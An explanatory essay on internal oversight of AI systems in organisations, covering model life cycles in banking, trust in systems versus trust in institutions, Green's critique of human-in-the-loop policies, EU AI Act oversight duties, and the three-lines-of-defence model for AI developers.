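# Oversight and review inside organisations that build and run AI systems

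## What is overseen, and who does the overseeing

The companies that build AI systems, and the banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies that run them, mostly decide for themselves whether to have a system, what data to train it on, when to release it, how to change it and when to switch it off. Internal oversight is how such an organisation checks those decisions. It includes review committees, testers who do not report to the builders, incident meetings, internal auditors, and rules about who must sign off on a release.

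External rules cover only some of what organisations do with AI. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028. In the United States, three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on statistical models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a bank's loan-scoring model but not its chatbot, for which the agencies refer the bank to its own governance.

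### One loan model, from proposal to retirement

*Audience* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the life of an AI system as a cycle of stages, with different people working in each. Software that a bank uses to score applicants for personal loans goes through much the same stages as a chatbot. NIST is now revising the framework.

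The lending division proposes the model, and its head, or a committee of senior managers if the project is large, decides whether the bank should have it. NIST wants that decision to rest on the system's risks, costs and benefits in its particular setting. People can easily skip asking whether they need AI at all. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society raised this question at a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), and urged organisations to consider non-technical solutions too. Approval at this stage commits money and staff, which makes it more expensive to reject the project later.

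Data scientists and engineers choose the records a model will learn from, while legal and privacy staff decide what they may use. In lending, these records are incomplete because the bank knows how its past borrowers repaid but not how the people it turned away would have. During training, developers choose the method, the variables and the outcome to predict, such as a missed payment within one year or within three. They tend to make these choices among themselves, but the Federal Reserve counts such judgements among the sources of a model's risk and describes development as more than a technical exercise.

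Developers also run the first tests, often on data from borrowers and periods that they held back from training. A second group, which banks call model validation, then looks for errors and limits and recommends any corrections or conditions.

Somebody must then decide whether the model goes live. *Identify stakeholders*, a customer guide from the software company SAS, gives the final say to a "model owner", who is also responsible for ethical considerations throughout the model's life. In a bank, the owner may well be the executive who asked for the model. Approval can come with conditions, such as a cap on loan size. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the Federal Reserve accepts that they may use it first if there is an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limits, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

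Once the model is running, operators compare its scores with repayments, and the owner decides whether to leave it alone, recalibrate it or rebuild it. The bank may also start using the same model for a new purpose, such as scoring car loans. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called maintenance a major and often overlooked risk, and warned against assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another. She gave the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses.

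The owner usually handles retiring the system as well, with legal and technical staff. The Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies NIST's framework advises against indiscriminate deletion. Other systems may depend on the scores, and an investigator may later need to learn why the bank refused somebody a loan.

### Oversight, review, accountability, audit and assurance

Suppose the bank retrains its model on newer data and wants to replace the old version with the new one. Several kinds of checks are relevant to this change, and people often use their names interchangeably.

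The validation group checks the new version against written criteria, such as no rise in its error rate for any age group, and records a pass, a fail or a pass with conditions. This is a review, meaning that one system, change or decision is examined against stated criteria and the result is recorded.

Oversight is the standing power and duty to watch a system and those who run it, and to intervene, so it continues after a review ends. The bank's risk committee has oversight if it sees the default figures every month and can order the lending division back to the old version even when no review is pending. Seeing the figures without that power is not enough. NIST suggests asking who receives the concern when someone believes that a system no longer meets the organisation's ethical standards, and whether that person can modify, limit or stop its use.

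Accountability means that a named person or body must explain a decision and bear consequences for it. If the head of lending approved the swap and defaults double, she must explain her decision to the board, and her bonus or job may depend on her explanation. She remains accountable for the decision even if the validators passed the model, though they are accountable for the quality of their review.

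In an audit, people who had no hand in the work examine whether a system or process meets set requirements. Internal auditors at a bank usually examine the process. According to the Federal Reserve, they judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff carry out its policies, and they generally would not repeat the work of developers or validators. An auditor might check whether each of the last thirty model changes has a validation record. The auditor also has to examine the criteria the validators used, because even complete records prove little if those criteria were weak.

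Assurance is evidence that a claim about a system or process is true, produced for someone who cannot check the claim directly. Most of the bank's directors cannot read the model's code, and neither can an investor who buys its loans. A validation or audit report serves as assurance once it reaches such people, and its reliability depends mostly on the competence and independence of whoever wrote it.

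An organisation may have review, oversight or accountability without having all three. A bank may carefully review every update to its credit-scoring model but have no oversight between updates, so nobody notices when a recession makes the scores useless. Another bank may hold an executive accountable for a model that no one reviewed, which establishes who is to blame but does little to protect borrowers.

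### Shneiderman's three levels

In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman listed fifteen oversight practices, grouped into three levels by how far from the code they take place. Each level has five practices.

The software team keeps audit trails (records of who did what and when), follows set workflows, tests whether the system works and whether it is biased, and builds interfaces that explain its outputs. At the industry level, Shneiderman placed government regulation, external audits by accounting firms, insurers who compensate for failures, civil society groups, and professional and research bodies. His earlier paper, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gives the reasoning: technical practices support reliability, management creates a culture of safety, and independent oversight supports trust. *Human-Centered AI* (2024),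 a review of his 2022 book, reports that the book made government regulation a separate fourth level.

Internal oversight sits mostly at the middle level, the organisation. Shneiderman's five practices there are:

- leadership commitment to safety
- hiring and training oriented to safety
- extensive reporting of failures and near misses
- internal review boards for problems and future plans
- alignment with industry standard practices

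He took them largely from fields where failures injure people. Leadership commitment is part of the idea of a safety culture, which was formally introduced after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, according to *Safety Culture* (Bisbey and colleagues, 2019). Safety-minded hiring and training draw on an older concern with how staff behave. *Promoting a Culture of Safety* reports that safety managers in various industries had recognised since the 1930s that most occupational injuries have a strong behavioural component. The chapter lists chemicals, petroleum and transport among the industries with a long record of promoting safety culture.

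The other three practices have more definite models. For reporting, Shneiderman pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and the US Food and Drug Administration's system for adverse events, which both collect reports of harm or close calls so that others can learn from them. His review boards follow those of hospitals, where managers and staff meet monthly to discuss what went wrong. Alignment with standards draws on models from engineering in general, including the standards groups of the engineers' association IEEE and the Capability Maturity Model, which grades how disciplined a software organisation's processes are.

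The practices do not always work in the fields they come from, and they may not transfer well to others. David Bates of Harvard told the National Academies workshop that medicine often relies on people to report harm spontaneously, which reduces harm less than doctors would like. He cited a recent study in which one in four hospital inpatients came to harm. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, added that rewarding people for being accident-free can teach them not to report accidents.

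*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what older disasters can teach AI developers, raises a deeper objection (AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells two classes apart). It rejects the idea that a safety culture is an instrument for managers to deploy. It argues that culture makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it, especially when incentives discourage it. A company could hold every monthly meeting on Shneiderman's list and still have engineers who keep quiet. That seems right, so an assessor who finds all five practices in place has only a starting point for further questions. A Research Features overview of Shneiderman's work also notes that each of his fifteen recommendations still needs research and testing to validate it, and that no industry is likely to adopt them all.

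### Developers and deployers

The three levels best fit a company that runs the AI systems it builds, but many organisations do not build their own. Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University told the National Academies workshop that many lack the resources to do so and will have to buy them.

A developer builds or commissions an AI system and supplies it, and a deployer runs the system in its own work. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that under Article 3 includes a body that has a system developed for it and places it on the market. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. The firm adds that a deployer can in some circumstances also become a provider, with a provider's duties.

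If the bank buys its loan model, the bank and the vendor each hold evidence that the other would need for a full review. The vendor can inspect the training data, the code and its own test results, but it may not see whether loan officers overrule the scores, whether the bank has begun to use them for car loans, or which borrowers repaid. The bank can see all of that, but the Federal Reserve warns that the vendor may withhold the underlying code, data or methodology as proprietary. NIST's *Appendix A* notes that the two companies may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

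The Federal Reserve still expects a bank that buys a model to validate it. The bank can ask how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, document any changes it makes for its own business, and compare the model's scores with what borrowers later did. That comparison doesn't require access to the code, but it comes late, since a three-year loan can take three years to go bad. The EU's AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems some help. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, providers must supply instructions for use and keep the system's automatically recorded logs for at least six months.

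Buying an AI system also changes who makes the decisions. The Center for Inclusive Change, commenting on a draft of the NIST framework, contrasted a benefits system designed jointly by buyer and developer with an off-the-shelf background-check product designed by the seller alone. It argued that procurement, deployment, monitoring and incident handling look different for the off-the-shelf product and involve different people, and that the draft life cycle might miss steps on the buyer's side. NIST's published list of tasks does include procurement, and assigns it to people with financial, legal or policy authority, who may have no training in how to question a model.

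### The people who know the system best

Inside an AI developer, the engineers who trained a model know more about it than their reviewers do, including which tests they skipped and which results surprised them. They are also paid, and often promoted, for releasing it. The central difficulty of internal oversight is that the people who know the most have a stake in the outcome, even when everyone acts in good faith. The ordinary pressures NIST lists are market incentives, groupthink, confirmation bias, and reluctance to abandon work after investing heavily in it.

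An obvious remedy is to have someone else do the checking. NIST describes organisations whose testers report through risk management or directly to executives, so that developers cannot easily bypass them. Some industries use the three lines model, in which one team manages a risk, a second challenges the first, and a third audits both. But checkers who are far removed from the work have to learn about it from the people they are checking.

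The Federal Reserve calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to do it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. Few people have all three. Someone who understands a new model well enough to fault it has often helped to build it, or hopes to work on the next one. Others have the expertise but lack the standing to get things changed. Melissa Valentine of Stanford told the National Academies workshop about a group of data scientists who worked closely with users but had little power in a mixed team, and who had to compromise on analytical practices they thought important.

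NIST and the banking agencies place different emphasis on separating reviewers from developers. NIST considers it best practice for the people who verify and validate a model to be separate from those who build and use it. The Federal Reserve also wants objectivity, but holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank arranges its risk function. The Federal Reserve's approach is sensible for an organisation with a handful of modellers, which could not staff a second group, but it is a weaker safeguard where a release is worth a great deal of money. An outsider can see from an organisation chart who reports to whom, but judging rigour takes expertise, and much of that expertise belongs to people working to a deadline.

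## How trusting an organisation differs from trusting the system in front of you

A loan officer who uses the bank's scoring model sees one applicant's score at a time and can compare it with the applicant's payslips. The bank's directors may never see a score, and they depend on the people who built, tested and now monitor the model. The officer has to decide how far to trust the model, while the directors have to decide how far to trust those people. Evidence that would justify her trust is often of little use to them, and vice versa.

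### A user's trust in a system

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A loan officer may trust a model and still ignore it on a busy day because opening it takes longer than deciding the case herself.

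Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and distrust falls short of them, and Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Encouraging staff to trust the system more would have helped in the mills but done harm on the ship.

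Lee and See add two finer measures of trust. Resolution is how far trust changes when the system's ability changes. If a new version of the loan model makes half as many mistakes and the officer's trust hardly changes, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how far her trust distinguishes between the system's parts or functions. The model may score salaried applicants accurately and self-employed ones poorly. An officer with a single overall opinion of it will then rely on it too little for salaried applicants and too much for self-employed ones.

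A user can decide how much to trust a system by looking at what it has done so far, how it works and what its designers built it for. Most users know only its past behaviour, and only in the cases they have handled themselves.

### Trust in an organisation

Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when people cannot watch directly. The bank's directors and customers are both in that position. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used account of trust within organisations. It defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. How much one party trusts another depends on the truster's general readiness to trust and on three qualities the truster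 sees in the other party.

Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a bank may be very good at predicting defaults but have nobody who can evaluate a chatbot. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so most people would not say that a company that consistently puts profit first has integrity. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive.

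Mayer and colleagues described one person's trust in another at work, and of their three grounds for trust, benevolence is the hardest to apply to a company. Their example is a mentor who is fond of a protégé. A company with half a million users has no such attachment to any of them. The nearest equivalent is probably a record of accepting setbacks, such as a delayed release, to protect people who could not have held it accountable for harming them. Even then, an outsider may find it hard to tell concern for users from concern for reputation.

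Qualities such as benevolence and integrity apply less well to an AI system than to the organisation that runs it. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) calls it "oddly anthropomorphic" to credit a machine with them. The people who decide how to use a scoring model can have good or bad intentions towards an applicant, but the model has none.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from two things that resemble it, predictability and cooperation under control. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so nobody brings him any. A developer that always releases on schedule, whatever its testers find, is predictable in the same way. People will also cooperate with someone they do not trust if they expect a third party to punish any cheating, because they are then less vulnerable. Much of internal oversight works like this. A borrower need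 not believe that the head of lending is a good person if a risk committee can stop her and has done so before, though the borrower then depends on the committee.

All of this concerns people's beliefs about an organisation, which may be wrong. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for decades that public debate focuses on trust when it should focus on trustworthiness, which is whether a person or body deserves to be relied on. In *What ought we do?*, a Holberg Prize interview, she describes trust as a response and says the difficulty is aligning it with trustworthiness, so that people trust the trustworthy and mistrust the rest. This is close to Lee and See's calibration, applied to people and institutions. *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for the REF, the UK's national assessment of research, says that placing trust intelligently takes some sense of others' competence, honesty and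 reliability in the specific matter. An executive who asks how to make customers trust the bank's AI should therefore first ask whether it deserves their trust, because if the bank's checks are poor, gaining that trust would leave customers worse off.

### What each can see

The two kinds of trust differ in who holds them, what evidence is available, and what anyone can do after an error.

| | Trust in a system | Trust in an organisation |
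|---|---|---|
| Who trusts | The person using it | Directors, customers, regulators, people affected by its decisions |
| What they trust | This system, for this task | The people and procedures that decide whether and how to run it |
| Evidence | Outputs the user has seen and can check | Test results, error rates, incident records, past decisions made under pressure |
| How errors show | One at a time, if the user notices | As rates and clusters, if somebody looks for them |
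| Remedy | Correct or ignore the output, or stop using the system | Restrict, retrain or withdraw the system, compensate people, discipline managers |

An invented example shows how much the difference in evidence matters. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, and the errors fall at random. A user who asks 20 questions a day has a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of getting a wrong answer that day, and a 55% chance of getting none in 30 days. If half a million people use the service as she does, it gives 10 million answers a day, about 10,000 of them wrong. Nearly 10,000 people get a wrong answer that day, and each has good reason to think it was a fluke.

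Suppose an update doubles the error rate. The user can expect 1.2 errors a month instead of 0.6, and she could not tell that from bad luck. A company that checks a random sample of 20,000 answers a day would find about 40 errors instead of about 20. Chance would very rarely produce a jump of that size, so the company could detect the change within a day.

Real errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the overall error rate is the original one in 1,000, but 50,000 of the day's questions concern one medicine and the chatbot gets 6,000 of those wrong, a rate of 12%. People who ask about other things meet fewer errors than they would if the errors were spread evenly, and may sincerely recommend the chatbot to somebody who takes the medicine. In the company's sample, about 12 of the 20 errors would concern that medicine, and a reviewer who sorted them by subject would see the cluster.

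The company holds all the chatbot's answers, but this is an advantage only if it pays someone to judge which are wrong. Users sometimes pool their complaints in public, but nobody outside the company knows how many answers were right, so the complaints don't show how often the chatbot is wrong. A user who spots the problem can protect herself by ignoring the chatbot on this subject, but only the company can fix or withdraw it for the other people asking.

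### Green's case against relying on the person at the screen

Many laws and policies depend on individuals to catch a system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. This is narrower than a standing power to watch a system and intervene. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

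Green's first objection is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Some defer too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Others depart from the algorithm's advice and make worse decisions. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

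The usual remedies worked poorly in the studies Green reviews. Explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use its predictions better, and sometimes led them to trust wrong recommendations. Making a model more transparent made people worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, but does not eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is the problem. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

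Green's second objection is that having a person oversee a flawed system makes it look safe enough to adopt and gives others someone to blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

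Green finds similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any decision, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

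Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm at all. He would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By trustworthy he means that its advice is validated and reliable, whatever people think of it.

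- Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- Where it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work, and too much human involvement may lower the quality of decisions.
- In the mixed cases people should decide by default, with the algorithm's help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

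An agency that wants staff to work with an algorithm would also have to show that they can do so. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the professionals who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

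At the second stage, the agency would publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure that US agencies already use to make regulations.

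His evidence against the lone checker is strong, and the first stage would suit a private company as well as an agency. A bank that describes its loan officers as a safeguard could give a group of them old applications, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the errors they catch. The second stage has no obvious counterpart in a bank, which answers to shareholders and regulators rather than voters. The case for institutional review is also less well tested than the case against individual checking. Cambridge's ordinance suggests that a public vote on technology is practicable, but it doesn't show that councillors assess algorithms any better than judges assess risk scores.

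### Why keep a person there at all

Green does not want algorithms to run without people. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also reports that people do better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The quality of individual checking therefore depends partly on how the organisation sets up the work, which is a reason to design that work properly before giving up on individual checking.

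There is also a moral argument, which is that some decisions depend on circumstances no designer foresaw, and a person affected may reasonably want somebody to consider hers. The model may rate a loan applicant as a bad risk because her income fell last year, while an officer who meets her can find out that she was caring for a dying parent. The bank's monthly figures would not reveal her case, since one wrongly refused loan has almost no effect on an average.

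Supporters of individual control tend to want it alongside organisational checks. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI* (2021), a set of replies to Shneiderman, one group of academics offers a pledge for designers to give users the final decision and provide redress. Another contributor points out that when the US Congress first authorised electronic surveillance in criminal investigations, it also required detailed annual reports on how well the technique worked, which Congress and the public still use fifty years later. The University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI* reports that Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology called human-in-the-loop oversight critical at the National Academies workshops on AI risk. She also noted that most users are not AI experts, and she wanted clearer guidance on when they should override a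 recommendation. Whoever writes that guidance has to have seen the system's error rates.

The organisation also relies on its users, whose corrections and complaints are often the first sign of a fault that its tests missed. The way it collects this feedback can make it less reliable. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University told the workshops about students in an AI-based surgical training programme who avoided mistakes because they feared a record of their errors, not because they had learned more. Loan officers who expect to have to justify every override may likewise decide that agreeing with the model is safer.

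I would not read Green's evidence as a case against the officer at the desk, then.

 It tells against counting her as the safeguard for faults that she cannot see from there.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duty

The EU's AI Act divides the oversight of a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. *Article 14* (European Commission, text as consolidated in July 2026) requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

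The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of an AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A bank subject to EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions meets the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

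If a bank bought its loan model from a vendor, the vendor would have to provide a way to override a score, and the bank would have to give the job of overriding scores to an officer who knows when to do it and whose manager lets her. If either the vendor or the bank fails, the other's work is largely wasted.

Green wrote when the Act was still a proposal, but his criticism applies to parts of the final text. Article 14 says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although in the studies he cites the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the deployer to test whether its overseers catch errors. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate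 for policing, migration, border control and asylum, and some of Green's worst examples come from policing. The duties to monitor and suspend in Article 26 are closer to what he wants, because they fall on the organisation.

Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the standalone high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The regulation attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

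The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. If a bank installs a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, neither article would apply to that model.

### People who never chose the system

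The loan officer can see the model's output and decide what to do with it, but the applicant usually can't. She may not know that a model scored her, she could not assess it if she did, and refusing to deal with it may mean going without a loan. Knowles and Richards argue that most of the public is in her position, subject to AI rather than using it. Their situation does not fit theories in which someone assesses a system and then chooses whether to rely on it.

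Knowles and Richards use sociological work to explain how people trust systems too large to inspect. A hospital patient, for example, sees a white coat and assumes that somebody checks who may wear one, rather than examining the doctor's qualifications herself. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they identify three things that support this kind of trust: signs whose meaning people understand, norms backed by visible penalties, and bodies with enough power to enforce them. Each can break down. Norms, for instance, lose their force if nobody punishes those who break them.

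They call the object of this trust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement around AI and explicitly excluding the companies that build or use it. The applicant therefore needs grounds to believe that competent people can examine the bank's models and stop bad ones, but she doesn't need to form a view of the model or even of the bank.

Knowles and Richards think that when companies explain their models to the public to earn trust, the explanations can erode it instead, because they imply that ordinary people must judge each system for themselves. Auditors do need to understand how a model reaches its results, so the company should document this for them. Knowles and Richards consider the records a company keeps for its own ethics board necessary but not enough, because the public would still depend on the company's goodwill. They also want people to remain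 free to challenge a system in court, partly because lawsuits would help to settle what counts as acceptable.

Knowles and Richards also list actions that should build public trust. Companies and regulators could announce when they detect and discontinue a harmful system, explain what they mean by "trustworthy" in terms of the public's worries, and display certificates backed by a genuine audit. Hiding failures would damage trust, and so would a flood of certificates that companies award themselves.

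### Trust without trustworthiness

Much of that list consists of things to show people, and an organisation can show them without doing the work behind them. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, O'Neill says that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are "not worth having". Knowles and Richards would agree, since they insist on real enforcement. The difficulty for their view is that an applicant who cannot judge a model cannot judge its auditor either, and a worthless certificate may look the same to her as a sound one.

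One study that Green reviews found that explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's recommendations even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Certificates and oversight boards might also increase trust without justification, though they differ enough from explanations that the study does not settle the matter. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI labelling, cites research on how certification affects the perceived trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring perceived trustworthiness can show a company whether a label persuades people, but not whether the labelled systems deserve their trust.

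A more useful experiment would borrow Lee and See's idea of resolution. Researchers would show people several systems, some reliable and some not, with labels from either a strict certifier or one that passes everything. If trust rose equally under both certifiers, the label would be working as advertising. The label would be helping people match their trust to a system's reliability if trust rose only for the reliable systems that the strict certifier had passed.

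Until there is more evidence of that kind, organisations can favour signals that are hard to produce without real oversight. If the bank's risk committee withdrew a scoring model in March, for example, the bank could announce this and explain what was wrong and how it will treat the people the model refused. Some customers may trust the bank less for a while, but the announcement gives them better evidence of oversight than a seal on the website, because a bank can display the seal even if its committee never stops anything.

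## Deciding who may approve, challenge and stop

Suppose that two days before an AI developer plans to release a new model, a tester finds that it gives more useful help with breaking into computer networks than the previous model did. The head of product thinks the filters around the model will block most misuse, and the head of risk disagrees. If nobody has decided beforehand who has the final say, whoever has more influence with the chief executive will probably prevail. That is unlikely to be the head of risk at a company that earns its money from new models.

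Before any review begins, a company needs to decide who can approve a release, who can challenge it and insist on an answer, and who can stop it. It needs to make the same decisions for systems already in use.

### The three lines in an AI company

Most banks divide these powers according to the three lines model. At the bank with the loan model, the lines are the lending division, the validation group and the internal auditors. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how a company that develops advanced AI could apply the model. He found no sign at the time that the big technology companies or the smaller research labs had adopted it, though some of their practices resembled it.

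| Line | Teams | Executive in charge | Who hears from them about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Product development and research | Chief technology officer or chief scientific officer | Chief executive and board |
| Second | Risk management, legal and compliance | Chief risk officer, chief compliance or legal officer | Chief executive and, from the chief risk officer, the board's risk committee |
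| Third | Internal audit | Chief audit executive | The board's audit committee |

The people who build a model are responsible for its risks. They work out what could go wrong, test the model for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risk by training it further or restricting who can use it. A research lead answers for one project, a manager above her for a wider area, and one executive for all of it. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's responsibility between two people, because each would then carry less of it.

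The risk and legal teams supply expertise that the builders lack and check whether the builders' precautions work. A legal team belongs in the first line, with the builders, if it has to make sure that the company complies with the law, because it is then managing a risk. It belongs in the second line, with the advisers, if it only writes opinions. At big technology companies, existing risk teams mostly worry about lawsuits and reputation. Schuett would widen their duties to cover harm to society rather than set up a separate AI risk team, because with two teams, each might assume that the other was handling a problem.

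Schuett thinks a company should generally avoid giving the job of challenger to its safety, ethics and policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. His sample organisation chart puts the head of alignment, whose researchers try to make models behave as intended, among the builders. That makes sense, because a safety researcher who helped train a model would otherwise be challenging her own work.

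Internal auditors oversee the organisation's supervisors. They can interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, look for weaknesses in the release procedure, or hire outsiders to attack a model and find what the other teams missed. They should also check whether the three lines work. Big technology companies generally have internal auditors who know little about AI, while the research labs have AI experts but usually no internal auditors. Schuett suggests that a lab could start by giving the task to one person.

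### How a disagreement reaches the board

Non-executive directors work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. If the heads of product and risk both report only to the chief executive, she can settle a disagreement between them and the board may never learn of it.

Schuett's design gives the board two other sources of information. The chief risk officer reports to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive, so the committee could hear of the objection in time to change the release. The chief audit executive reports to the audit committee, perhaps months later, and could tell it that the company had released four models that year over the risk team's objections. The directors could then see that their chief executive habitually overrules her risk staff, and change the procedure or replace her.

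Neither internal auditors nor a risk officer is certain to challenge management effectively. Schuett acknowledges that people in other industries often see internal auditors as arriving too late and siding with management, which he attributes to how companies set up the function and whom they hire. A risk officer may also hesitate to go over the head of the person who sets her pay. Regular meetings with the directors, without the chief executive present, would let her raise an objection more easily, because she wouldn't have to request a special meeting first.

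An outside auditor can also inform the board, but Schuett sees this as a supplement to internal audit, not a replacement. Outsiders may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and most audits cover only a single point in time.

### What critics say about the three lines

The most common complaint about the three lines of defence model is that it blurs responsibility. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's work on banks: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A builder may take less care because the risk team will check her work, and the risk team may check less because the auditors come next. Three weak checks then give the organisation a false sense of security.

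Other critics focus on the people in each line. Arndorfer and Minto, writing about past failures in finance, observed that companies have rewarded risk-takers for profit over caution. They found that risk teams often sat too close to the profit-makers and lacked the skill to challenge them, and that the quality of audits depended on the individual auditors. Zhivitskaya added that risk teams may, without realising it, see only what the builders choose to show them. She also reported the complaint that the model is bureaucratic and expensive, which is a bigger problem for a lab of 200 people than for a bank.

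Schuett takes these problems seriously but does not think they are reason enough to reject the model. Two teams can each assume that the other is dealing with a risk, so that neither does, and writing down who does what should expose some of those gaps. Critics have proposed adding a fourth line of regulators and external auditors, and even a five-part version, but more lines could make the confusion worse.

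His reply works better against blurred duties than against false security. A company can fix blurred duties by making one named person responsible for each risk. False security is harder to spot because the organisation chart looks the same whether or not the challengers do anything. A director could check by asking for the last three releases that the risk team delayed or changed, and be suspicious if there are none.

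The model is widely used, but the evidence that it reduces risk is weak. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, excluding those who did not know it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it keeps risks at an acceptable level. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and perceived risk may differ from actual risk.

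Schuett concludes that a company should ask how to implement the three lines of defence model well rather than whether it is effective. That is sensible advice for a company that needs some structure and has no better-tested one. But a company's announcement that it has three lines gives outsiders only weak evidence about its safety.

### Advice or a veto

A challenger can have the power to advise, delay or refuse, and OpenAI gives different powers to different bodies. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, issued in April 2025, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update for the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a major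 release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

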